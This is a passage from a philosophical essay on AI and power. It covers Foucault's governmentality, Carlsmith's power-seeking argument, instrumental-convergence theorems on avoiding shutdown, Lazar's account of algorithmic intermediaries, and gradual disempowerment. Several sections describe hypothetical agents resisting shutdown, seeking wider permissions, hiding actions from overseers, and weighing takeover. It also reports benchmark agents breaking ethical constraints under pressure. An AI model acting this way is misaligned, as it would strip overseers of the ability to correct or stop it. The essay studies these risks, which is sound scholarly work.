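Fukui's follow-up results are mixed. *Alignment Backfire* (Fukui, 2026) reports four studies with 1,584 simulations in total. In the largest study, alignment instructions increased dissociation in 15 of 16 languages. *Invisible Orchestrators* added 365 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With heavy alignment instructions, groups with a hidden coordinator scored about one standard deviation higher on dissociation than groups with an open leader, but the alignment instructions had no significant effect on dissociation (p = 0.379).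 In a separate task, every team found at least one of three errors planted in a software specification, whatever its instructions or leadership. Fukui registered his hypotheses after collecting the data on dissociation but before analysing them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 may already have received so much alignment training that extra instructions added little, but the same explanation could be given for almost any null result. The simulations fit the pastoral reading but give it little support. Their most consistent finding, that hidden control affects a group of agents more than open control does, has little to do with how developers train those agents.

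### Whether an AI can be a free subject

Foucault might have rejected extending his theory of power to AI agents, because he held that power acts only on free subjects, who could act otherwise. *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?* (Ayala, 2026) collects the relevant passages. Foucault used the word "capacity" for what people do to things when they modify, use, consume or destroy them. He also said that there would be no power relation between two people if one were completely at the other's disposal.

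On a strict reading, then, a developer who retrains a model exercises capacity, as a smith does when reshaping a blade. Fukui's version makes the problem worse, because he argues that alignment makes resistance "structurally impossible", and Foucault's condition rules out a subject that cannot resist.

Ayala wants to relax the condition. He argues, by analogy with speciesism, that excluding machines from power relations is itself an exercise of power. He also argues that generative models resist in a way of their own. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a score s, and converts the scores into probabilities:

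p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

T is a setting called temperature, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. With only two candidates, scored 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. The software then draws a token at random from this distribution, so the output can be relevant and still go beyond what the user wanted. Ayala calls this "oblique generativity" and regards it as resistance.

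Resistance is weak if an operator can remove most of it by lowering T. Foucault's free subject is someone who can respond to being governed, for instance by refusing or evading, rather than someone who behaves randomly. The analogy with speciesism also has a gap, because critics of speciesism can point to the interests of animals, and Ayala would need to identify something comparable in machines. He also notes that Alliez and Lazzarato object to Foucault's condition because it neglects colonized people and others with very little freedom. That is a good reason to relax the condition for people, but it does not obviously justify relaxing it for a language model.

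An agent with tools comes closer to meeting Foucault's condition than a chatbot does. If a job board limits automated messages, the recruiting agent may switch to email, so it has more than one course of action and its choice depends on the rule. Under Foucault's condition, retraining an AI or shutting it down treats it as a thing, while setting its budget, permissions and rules resembles governing it, because the result depends on how the agent responds.

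It follows, oddly, that governmentality applies least to an AI under complete control and best to one that can get round its rules. Anyone who extends the theory to agents on these grounds accepts that what a system can do matters, not only how people regard it. That is hard to reconcile with Timaite and Castelle's position.

### Two models in the same position

Suppose the firm replaces the model behind its recruiting agent but keeps the same instructions, budget and permissions. The old model stopped writing to people in the town, but the new one continues. The outcome has changed even though nobody's view of the agent has. Fukui's four models likewise reacted differently to censorship in the same facility. If agency is only a status that people confer, something else has to explain the difference.

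The best reply uses Timaite and Castelle's own distinction. Systems can differ in flexibility while accountability still depends on the people around them. Two guard dogs may react differently to the same visitor, but a court would hold the owner responsible in either case. A structural theorist can add that differences between models have institutional causes. In Fukui's simulations, DeepSeek-V3 gave no response on some topics because a filter outside the model deleted its outputs, and Fukui traces that filter to Chinese regulation.

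This reply succeeds for responsibility, but anyone who makes it must concede something about explanation. Even if an employee's caution comes from her upbringing, a manager who wants to predict what she will do tomorrow still needs to know how cautious she is. Similarly, the firm's permissions determined what either model could do, but they do not explain why only one model dropped the town. If systems can differ in flexibility, then much of what Chan and colleagues call increasing agency exists under another name, and the dispute with them is partly about terminology.

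### Whether the theory could be wrong

Structural theorists have now applied their ideas to credit scores, feeds, agents and model training, which raises the suspicion that the ideas would fit anything. For example, Fukui interprets alignment as pastoral power in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* and, in *Alignment Backfire* from the same month, as what Foucault called a security apparatus, which manages how often harms occur across a population instead of forbidding them. Alignment might have both aspects. But if a rise in dissociation means the model has internalized its governors, and no rise means it had already done so, the theory has predicted neither result.

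The Knight Institute essay openly declines to test its view against accounts of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). It argues that a complex description is by definition more likely to be accurate than a stylized argument. Without that test, the accuracy of the description is not evidence that AI will never become an actor in its own right.

Defenders can answer that governmentality is a way of finding questions, and that specific claims developed with it can still be refuted. Fukui names results that would count against his own claims, such as finding no relationship between the complexity of the constraints and dissociation. By that standard, his study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is evidence against them, at least for that model. Salvaggio's questions about who benefits from agents and who loses are not predictions, so nothing an agent does could refute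 them, but they also cannot show that agents lack power.

The claim that position explains power is easier to test. Researchers could give two models the same recruiting task under wide and narrow permissions, run each of the four combinations 100 times, and count how often the agent excludes a whole town. If both models do so in about 40 runs with wide permissions and about 5 with narrow ones, position would explain nearly all the variation. If one model does so in about 40 runs and the other in about 5, whatever the permissions, position within the firm would explain almost none of it. A structural theorist might respond that the developers' incentives had produced both models. For that to be a prediction rather than an explanation after the fact, she would have to say before the test which developer's model would exclude the town more often.

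## The case that AI agents become holders of power

A structural theorist explains the recruiting agent's behavior by the permissions the firm gave it. People who worry about misalignment start from the agent's goal and argue that a capable enough agent would try to widen its permissions, because wider permissions help with almost any goal. If they are right, software can be A in Dahl's definition, the party that has power over another, and can resist when people try to take that power away.

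### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known careful version of the argument comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (such as research, hacking, strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with more power.
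2. Developers and others have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
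6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and all six together about 5%. This implies a probability of about 8% that the other five are all true if the first is. In May 2022 he raised the joint estimate to more than 10%. He calls these estimates subjective and highly unstable.

He uses "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that results from problems with a system's objectives, so an agent that deletes a file because of a simple bug is not misaligned in his sense. By his modest standard, a system plans if we can predict its behaviour well enough by treating it as choosing actions to pursue objectives, based on a model of the world. The Go program AlphaGo meets this standard, but a thermostat does not. AlphaGo's model covers only the Go board, however, so it doesn't include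 what more computing power would do for the program. If the recruiting agent asked the IT department for a payroll login because it had worked out that the system would show how much each candidate's present colleagues earn, it would be seeking power on a very small scale.

Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking because it makes mistakes harder to correct. A nuclear meltdown does enormous harm, but the contamination has no goal that would lead it to spread or evade cleanup. An agent that needs its permissions to reach its goal has a reason to keep them, and so to hide what it is doing from anyone who might revoke them.

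This also gives Carlsmith an answer to the comparison between AI agents and ministries. He counts states and companies as human agents because they remain limited by human abilities and guided in important ways by human values. A ministry in which software had replaced every clerk would no longer be limited or guided in these ways, so the comparison is least reassuring for the most automated ministries.

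### Why more options are usually better

The argument depends on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with most goals. A small example shows why someone might believe this idea without knowing anything about an agent's goals.

Suppose an agent has two moves. It can let its operators switch it off, which leads to a single end state, A, or it can stay on and then choose between two end states, B and C. Nobody knows what the agent values, so we draw a reward for each state at random, in the same way each time. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. The agent should let itself be switched off if that state is A and stay on if it is B or C, so staying on is the best move two times in three. If staying on let it choose among nine end states instead of two, staying on would be the best move nine times in ten. This result doesn't depend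 on the agent fearing being switched off or enjoying running.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general version. They work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total reward possible, with later rewards counting for less. They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, on average, across many possible reward functions:

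POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which they subtract because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. (That this matches the two in three above is a coincidence, since one number is a reward and the other a probability.)

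The theorem covers every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. Suppose one move opens up a set of options that includes a relabelled copy of everything the other move offers, and neither set can be reached by another route. Then the first move is optimal under at least as many shuffles as the second. In the small example, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be shuffled in six ways, four of which put the 3 on B or C. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), shows that in one toy environment avoiding the shutdown state is best under at least three-quarters of the shuffles, where the earlier proof guaranteed only half. It suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

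The theorem concerns optimal policies, which exist for every reward function whether or not any training process would find them. A trained agent has learned from limited experience and may follow habits that earned reward in training without maximizing anything. Its developers also chose the training to produce particular behaviour, so its goals are not random. Turner and colleagues leave learned policies to future work, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

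The theorem is a strange one to use against structural theories, because its explanation depends on how the agent's options are arranged and hardly at all on what the agent wants. A structural theorist could almost claim it as her own, but she would need to accept that software has options.

### Which kinds of power agents would want

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much of this holds under fewer assumptions. His agent faces a decision tree in which each branch makes a range of lotteries available. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and that its utilities are random in a weak sense: no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of preferences is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between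 all outcomes. He then tests four meanings of "wider".

| Notion of power | The more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | More likely than not to choose it |
| Interiority | A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the other's range, and more | At least as likely to choose it, but perhaps no more |
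| Permuted interiority | A range that extends in every direction beyond a relabelled copy of the other's | More likely than not to choose it |

Survival, money, energy and computing power are all convergent in at least the weakest sense. Survival is a good example of inclusion, because a surviving agent could probably get the same outcome as a destroyed one by doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power come closer to interiority, since they improve an agent's chances whatever its goal.

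But most real choices involve giving something up, so neither option contains the other. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can avoid this problem. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two kinds of control. With a veto, it can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. With a boost, it can raise one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with the rest should take the veto, which guarantees it a good result, while the boost leaves a 1/6 chance of the bad one. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the boost, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Asking which option offers more power doesn't help to predict the choice. That requires knowing something about the agent's goals, which the argument from instrumental convergence was supposed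 to make unnecessary.

Tarsney makes one important exception, for absolute or near-absolute power. Almost every utility maximizer would prefer being able to bring about any or nearly any outcome to almost every other position. The argument therefore predicts a good deal about an agent with a real chance of near-absolute power, but much less about agents in a world like the present one, where many parties check one another and seeking power is risky.

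Tarsney's notion of power is also "power to", and people can have a lot of it without having power over each other. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings, and who would each give way if anyone asked for something different. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes a contest once people want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power means disempowering others, although Carlsmith's fifth premise depends on the answer.

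### Whether ordinary misalignment is enough

The most direct objection to the argument concerns how bad an agent's goals would have to be. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful but denies that much follows from this. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that a forecast of catastrophe requires what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that most agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. In his view, it isn't enough that power would help most agents, or even that most would pursue some of it.

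Misalignment, as most writers define it, is not enough to show that AI agents would become holders of power. An AI system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, since nobody intended that goal, but it would not be dangerous. According to Thorstad, a dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that its concern for people hardly counted. The known failures are much milder. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks that systems trained on most of human knowledge are much less likely to make such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused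 and gave sensible moral reasons.

That exchange shows that the model could give the right answer, but it is weak evidence of what an agent with tools does when its goal conflicts with its instructions. The agent incidents of 2026 are better evidence of that than any conversation.

Thorstad's objection to the theorem is stronger. Suppose developers replace the single "off" state in the small example with three harmless ones, in which the agent counts sheep, goats or cows forever. Three of the five end states now lie behind the shutdown move, so by the same counting method shutdown is the best move three times in five. Thorstad calls his version of this Dreamland. If the method is sound, developers have an easy way to make most agents choose shutdown. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would see that all three states amount to being switched off, then counting states doesn't reliably show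 whether an agent would resist shutdown. Thorstad also doubts that an agent with good values was merely lucky to avoid a shuffled version of them. Someone who helps an old lady across the road could, mathematically, have had a robber's values, but that doesn't mean he nearly did.

The best reply to Thorstad comes from an earlier paper that answers other critics. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that an AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities would gain very large benefits from disempowering humanity, with few drawbacks. Having a better direct route to its goal wouldn't stop it from also seeking power if it could do both, and it wouldn't have to be a perfect maximizer. Even if training produced a bundle of competing habits instead of one clear goal, the system would probably be able to plan, because planning is so useful, and it would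 then recognize that power would help it.

A simple inequality shows how far this answers Thorstad. Let B be how much a takeover would advance an agent's goals, C the effort and risk involved, and H the weight the agent gives to people staying in control. The agent attempts the takeover if B > C + H. Suppose B is 100, C is 150 and H is 500. Making the agent vastly more capable might cut C to 1, but the moral obstacle, H, would still be 500, so the agent would not attempt the takeover, because 100 is less than 501.

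Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do have an argument that affects B, however. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals, which have no limit in time or space and are better served by extreme amounts of power than by moderate amounts. An agent told to fill twelve technician posts gains nothing by filling a thirteenth. Luna's instruction to turn a profit has no such limit, so for a capable enough successor, B might eventually exceed any fixed H. The dispute then depends on what goals companies set and how much weight training puts on human control, neither of which a theorem about shuffled rewards can settle.

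The two sides disagree even about whether people would want to rule the world. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, following Carlsmith, find it plausible that many humans would take control of humanity if they could do it securely. Thorstad thinks most normal people find the idea unappealing. Neither side offers much evidence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that their argument is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical work, which seems about right.

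### AI as a fourth actor in society

Some writers conclude that AI holds power without predicting what a future agent would want. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that certain advanced AI systems have become a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The paper describes this claim as functional, not ontological. Lawyers and political scientists already treat states and companies as actors because of their position and effects, without supposing that a company has feelings, and the paper proposes treating some AI systems the same way. It sorts power into five types (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) and maps how power moves between the four actors.

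Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues mainly criticize regulating AI by analogy. The European Union's AI Act, for example, treats AI systems at different points as products that need safety checks, as infrastructure, and as intermediaries that owe people information. Each analogy brings in its own body of law, and all of them rest on the assumption that AI is a tool someone uses. They think AI systems now exercise power directly, whereas earlier technologies mostly amplified existing actors, as the printing press amplified speech. They propose checks and balances among the four actors, modelled on federalism and the separation of powers.

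The functional approach avoids the argument about random goals, but it makes it hard to tell where the new actor begins. Its examples include systems that screen job applicants, decide on loans and curate information, which structural theories were built to explain. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that AI systems shape outcomes in ways that are not fully predictable and that nobody can fully attribute to a single human. Young's account of homelessness shows that this is equally true of a housing market. A company also has its own property, contracts and standing in court, which no ranking model has. The claim that an AI system is an actor is more convincing for an agent like Luna, which had a budget and wrote the rules for its staff, but Luna spent Andon Labs' money and the lab could switch it off. Swapping the model, as with the recruiting agent, would help settle whether the agent or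 the enterprise is the actor. If the results stay much the same, it is the enterprise.

### Power that the law cannot reach

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, makes a more radical claim about the same institutions, which is that the law stops applying to what a trained model does as an autonomous agent. He calls this "a-legality", the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl's term for conduct that a legal order can't classify as either legal or illegal. When a company copies text from the internet to train a model, the company and the copyright holders disagree about whether this is lawful, but both accept that the law applies. Veitch thinks it doesn't apply to the agent's later actions because the agent is not a legal person, has no intentions in the law's sense, and doesn't respond to punishment. A court can't meaningfully try or jail software that can copy itself elsewhere, as it could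 a human spy. For the same reason, Veitch expects authoritarian governments to have as much difficulty as democracies.

Veitch presents AI's power as the next step after governmentality. In Foucault's history, techniques for directing people's conduct developed alongside the sovereign's power to make laws. Governments came to depend on these techniques, which law could not hold to account, and the state mattered less as a result. Veitch sees a similar process in AI. He argues that its power does not come from law or the state and does not need their authorization. Governments adopt AI for efficiency and then find that they can't govern it. Rouvroy and Berns describe machines that still reflect their designers' expectations, but the operations Veitch describes have become independent of the people who built them.

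Veitch compares applying law to AI agents with reading a criminal statute to a horse. But the law has for centuries held owners responsible for their horses, and Chan and colleagues' analogy with negligent hiring would extend this approach to agents. The firm that deployed the recruiting agent has an address, a bank account and managers whom a court can punish. Access rules such as a job board's also constrain an agent, whether or not punishment can deter it. So a-legality is a poor description of most agents in use. It better fits an example Veitch takes from Hu and co-authors, of agents that run on blockchains (shared ledgers that no single party controls) and manage their own money and computing resources. If nobody owns such an agent, or nobody can find the owner, courts can't hold an owner responsible. How common these agents will become is an empirical question, and Veitch is far more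 certain that law and democracy can't cope than his evidence justifies.

### What goals add, and what they leave out

All these writers would say that structural theories miss something, but Carlsmith's objection is the most precise. Structural theories explain an outcome by an actor's position, so they have to treat that position as given, but a power-seeking agent would change its own position. If a regulator tells a lender to stop using applicants' districts, the lender's credit model doesn't look for a way to keep using them. An agent that needed the districts to reach its goal might find a substitute or conceal that it was still using them. An investigator who studied only the permissions the lender had granted would then be studying the wrong permissions.

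Dahl's subtraction would apply directly to AI agents if one dropped his rule that only humans count. By his measure, an agent has power over people if they would very probably lose control of some system with the agent running and very probably keep control otherwise. That would also defeat the structural claim that power needs no holder, at least for that outcome.

The argument explains much less about how an agent gets its first permissions. Carlsmith's second premise is that people will have strong incentives to build systems that plan and understand power. He thinks that such systems will be useful, that building them may be the most efficient way to automate some tasks, and that planning may emerge anyway as systems grow more sophisticated. He also lists reasons for doubt, such as the advantages of specialized tools and the chance that the danger will deter developers. All of these considerations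 concern developers and their customers rather than an AI system's goals. The recruiting agent can ask for the payroll login only because a firm has already given it an email account and someone in the IT department is used to approving requests.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues mostly start from the place that AI systems already have in institutions, but Veitch offers an explanation of how they got there, based on incentives and rules. Investors and governments want growth and a competitive advantage, AI promises to reduce the need for human labour, and the law allows companies to take the risk. Nobody has to intend the result. Competitive pressure could lead firms to hand over authority in this way even if no AI system ever sought it.

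## The case that algorithmic power works through structure and agency at once

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argues that software combines the power of a social structure with that of an identifiable agent. He also gives a test for when an AI system exercises power itself instead of only serving the people who run it.

He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs or desires. This is broader than Dahl's definition because it includes making people better or worse off even if their behavior doesn't change.

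### Power over, power between and power through

Lazar writes about the Algorithmic City, his name for the network of relationships that people conduct through software. An "algorithmic intermediary", such as a feed, an online marketplace or a chatbot, connects people and adjusts how they connect. Software that only informs someone's decision doesn't count, so the theory leaves out a risk score that a judge reads before granting bail. It probably also leaves out the ranking model in the hiring example, since a recruiter read the list and dealt with the applicants herself. The recruiting agent does count, because it wrote to candidates and negotiated with them for the firm.

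Companies that design or deploy an intermediary gain power over its users. A marketplace can ruin a seller by changing its search results. In Meta's virtual world, Horizons, the software keeps avatars apart, so users can't grope one another and Meta doesn't need a rule against it. When Lazar writes that an intermediary has power over people, he usually means only that it gives the company behind it this power.

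Intermediaries also affect power between users. If a crowd harasses someone on a social network, the platform may have made that easy and rewarding, but other people did the harassing. Finally, intermediaries change society through the relationships they mediate. Chatbots very quickly made some familiar ways of assessing students unreliable, although no developer set out to change education. This third kind of power, which Lazar calls "power through," is the closest to what structural theorists study, because its results are often unintended and come from many people's responses to the software.

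### Why software is both structural and agential

Lazar borrows an image from the philosopher John Dewey to distinguish two ways of governing a relationship. Extrinsic power, such as laws and walls, works like the banks of a river, setting limits within which people deal with one another directly. Intermediary power is more like the bonds between the water molecules, because it partly makes up the relationship and so determines what people can do in it.

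Intermediary power can be structural or agential. A language is structural in Lazar's sense, since it makes some things easy to say and others almost impossible, and no one person can change it. Iago in *Othello* has agential power. He carries messages between people, learns what each of them believes, and adapts his lies to those beliefs, but he can manipulate only a few people at a time.

| Kind of power | Example | Reach | Who can change it |
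|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic | A criminal law | Everyone in a country | A legislature, usually slowly |
| Structural intermediary | A language | Everyone who speaks it | Many people together, over a long time |
| Agential intermediary | A matchmaker | A few relationships | The matchmaker, at once |
| Algorithmic intermediary | A social media feed | Up to billions of people | The company's managers, at once |

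Software reaches as widely as a structure and can still adapt to each person. Lazar's examples include Aladdin, the investment platform of the asset manager BlackRock, which he says manages $22 trillion. Another is Mark Zuckerberg's decision to change Facebook's News Feed so that it spread less politically polarizing material.

Lazar thinks this combination of structure and agency solves a problem that Young and Foucault left open. Critics of purely structural power have trouble saying who should change it, because it results from what many people do without coordinating. An algorithmic intermediary has owners who can adjust it, so a critic can name the people responsible and tell them what to change.

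The philosopher Renée Jørgensen wrote *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (2023) as a commentary for the book in which Lazar planned to include the essay. She thinks he exaggerates how much software differs from law. She distinguishes options that exist only because an institution recognizes them, such as being a legal parent, from general-purpose ones, such as speaking. Whoever controls recognition can remove the first kind quickly, without anyone having to obey. The Italian city of Padua, for example, retroactively removed mothers who hadn't given birth from their children's birth certificates. General-purpose options are hard to suppress in any medium. When Chinese censors blocked criticism in 2022, protesters held up blank paper in the street and filled posts online with the word "good".

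If Jørgensen is right, some legal structures are as easy to change as a feed, and for the same reason. She also points out that power over people can be diffuse, with no particular agent exercising it, even where someone has set and enforced the norms. This doesn't refute Lazar's claim that a platform's managers can change its feed. But it means that how easily an arrangement can be corrected depends on who controls it, so we can't assume correction is easy just because the arrangement runs on software.

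### When an AI system itself exercises power

Lazar treats the software in most intermediaries as a tool of its owners. He makes an exception when a system's decisions materially affect people's prospects, options or attitudes in ways that its designers and deployers could not foresee and control. In those cases, the system itself exercises power, and its owners also exercise power through it. By this test, a hiring firm and its AI agent could both have power over the same candidate.

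For Lazar's purposes, a system is enough of an agent if it can represent its surroundings and act in them to achieve a set of goals. It doesn't have to be conscious, and passing the test doesn't imply that it is morally responsible for anything. Unpredictability alone would be too broad a test. If a school allocates places by drawing lots, nobody can foresee who will get one, but it would be odd to say that the draw had power over the children, because it doesn't represent them or aim at anything.

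Lazar's main example is a language model that interprets its own written principles. In constitutional AI, the model revises and ranks its own answers. One copy writes two answers to each of many prompts, and another copy ranks them against a principle from a list called the "constitution". The developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers, then uses the scores to train the original model by reinforcement learning. Anthropic's first constitution for Claude drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Its principles overlapped and sometimes conflicted, and none took priority over the others.

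Suppose one principle favours privacy and another favours access to justice, and a tenant asks how to find her landlord's home address to serve him legal papers. The copy that ranks the answers gives a higher rank to one that withholds the address. If it does the same in thousands of similar cases, the finished model will generally refuse such requests from tenants, although nobody at the company decided that privacy matters more than access to justice. In Lazar's view, the model has exercised power because it settled the conflict and removed an option from the tenant.

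This is also why Lazar sees alignment as a way of governing users. A company that trains a model not to explain how to make a bomb limits what its users can do, and in his view the model governs them alongside the company.

Newer constitutions may leave models just as much to interpret. Lorenzo Manuali, a member of MINT Lab, the research group that Lazar directs, argues that Claude's new constitution leaves moral terms such as "wellbeing" and "fairness" too vague to settle what the model should do. The lab's 2026 newsletter *Coding Agents for Philosophers, New Journal, Weekly Updates* summarizes his critique.

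However, the model's power depends partly on how thoroughly the company tests it. If the company ran 10,000 requests for addresses and found that the model refused 92% of them, it could foresee the pattern and probably change it. If it then released the model unchanged, the refusals would be largely the company's policy. Lazar's test therefore implies that people can investigate a system's share of power, and that this share can shrink even if the system doesn't change.

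### Whether people can correct what they don't control

Lazar claims that people can correct algorithmic power more easily than other structural power, because identifiable actors can adjust the software. In a neighbouring paragraph, Lazar also claims that a system holds power itself when its decisions escape those actors' control. Lazar doesn't compare the two claims there, but together they imply that the more of the power belongs to the system, the less of it the owners can correct. The advantage of Lazar's account over Young's would then shrink as agents become more capable. Jørgensen's objections don't address this problem.

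The best reply is that owners can lose control of single decisions and still control the system that makes them. Suppose a feed shows each of a million users 100 posts a day. No engineer can foresee which of the 100 million slots will go to political posts, but managers can give such posts less weight in the ranking, which might cut their share from 6% to 3%. Similarly, the hiring firm's managers couldn't foresee that their agent would stop writing to people in one town, but they can tell it to write to every town, narrow its permissions, replace its model or return the work to a recruiter.

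People already accept this kind of control over other people. A legislature can't foresee every judge's ruling, but it can change the law that judges apply. Designers can also try to preserve such control when agents pass work along a chain. MINT Lab's newsletter describes a proposal by Matija Franklin and colleagues for "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for authority. The proposal also gives each agent narrower permissions than the one before it.

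So the two claims don't contradict each other. But control over deployment is less precise than control over decisions, and that weakens the reply. Suppose the recruiting agent saves the firm £200,000 a year, and dropping the town costs the people there £30,000 in wages. If changing one instruction would reliably solve the problem for £500, a fairly conscientious firm would do it. If the only reliable remedy were to switch the agent off, the firm would have to give up £200,000 to save other people £30,000, and it probably wouldn't. An agent that saved £2 million would be even harder to give up. Lazar argues that people won't renounce algorithmic intermediaries because the benefits are too great. Owners will therefore rarely switch them off, especially the most capable systems.

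Being able to change a system is also different from being able to correct it. Lazar notes that developers can't formally guarantee how a large language model will behave. A manager who rewrites the agent's instructions may have to run another hiring round to learn whether she has solved the problem or moved it to a different town.

Someone also has to notice the problem first. Lazar points out that a law has to be public to guide people's conduct, which also lets them see it and object. He calls this an "accidental virtue" because it is a by-product of how law works. To show how software can lack it, he imagines a city called Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their time online and the software removes every forbidden option in advance. Its rulers don't have to announce the rules, since nobody can break them. The people in the dropped town are already in a similar position, because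 they never learn there was a job. The managers might not learn that the town was dropped either, if they relied on the agent's summaries. By Lazar's definition, an agent that shapes what its managers believe has some power over them too.

Accountability weakens before control does. A court can ask an official why she used her discretion as she did, and her superiors can discipline her if she abused it. Lazar argues that a language model, which also exercises discretion, gives people no comparable grounds for trust and can't answer for its performance. The firm's managers can answer for having used the agent, but they may not be able to explain why it dropped the town.

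The reply mostly succeeds for an agent like this one, since the firm can still stop the agent. The claim about correction fails completely only when nobody can stop a system. In a footnote, Lazar considers a Pre-Emptopolis that algorithms govern alone, with no living designers to hold accountable. He thinks people should still ask whether the algorithms have a right to govern. But he would lose his reason for preferring algorithmic power to a language or a labour market, because critics would have no identifiable actor to address.

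### Lazar's later work on agents

*Philosophy & Public Affairs* published the essay in January 2025. It was also due to appear in a book, *Connected by Code*, but MINT Lab's list of publications includes only the journal version. In later work, Lazar changes some of the assumptions around the test but does not offer a new test.

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) argues that an AI system without any feelings could in principle be a person. It uses the philosopher John Rawls's conception of the person, which requires two capacities, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. In 2023, Lazar briefly defended the view that this possibility was a reason to abandon Rawls's conception. The paper concerns moral status, but it affects the reply about deployment because, if an agent were a person, its owners would need a moral justification for switching it off as well as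 the practical ability to do so. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't believe that current systems have the two capacities, or that future ones will acquire them unless developers deliberately build them in.

Lazar's slides *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, written after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, show more concern about control than the essay did. The essay treated alignment mainly as a way for companies to govern users. In the slides, Lazar calls a system aligned if it responds appropriately to the reasons that apply to it, and he warns that agents depart from norms they understand. The MINT Lab newsletter, a digest that software writes and Lazar curates, reports a benchmark result of this kind. Under pressure to meet performance targets, leading agents violated ethical constraints 30–50% of the time, and many recognized the violation when judging it afterwards. If that result holds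 outside the benchmark, a company can't control an agent's decisions just by teaching it what the rules mean.

Lazar also recognizes that the risks of powerful AI create pressure to centralize authority over it, and he thinks centralization would undermine liberal democratic values. He prefers agents that advocate for their users to agents that large platforms control. Such agents would reduce the platforms' power, but their faults would be harder to correct. A platform that ran one agent for a million job-seekers could fix a fault for all of them with one change. If a million people ran their own agents, each would have to fix the fault separately, and those whose agents gained from it would have little reason to. The result would resemble Young's housing market, where each person can change a little but nobody can change the outcome alone.

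## Disempowerment through competition, without power-seeking

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future through many separate choices, even if no AI seeks power. In this account, firms, governments and private individuals hand work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, and those who hold back lose ground to those who don't.

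### Six claims about society

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly than most writers on AI. They mean the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, and the system can be an AI model, an economy or a state. An economy is fairly well aligned in this sense if someone who wants coffee can reliably buy it, although the farmers, hauliers and baristas who supply it mostly work for their own reasons. The argument has six steps:

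1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them aligned partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, people lose influence over them by both routes, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
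4. These systems already reward some outcomes that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If the failures grow, especially together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

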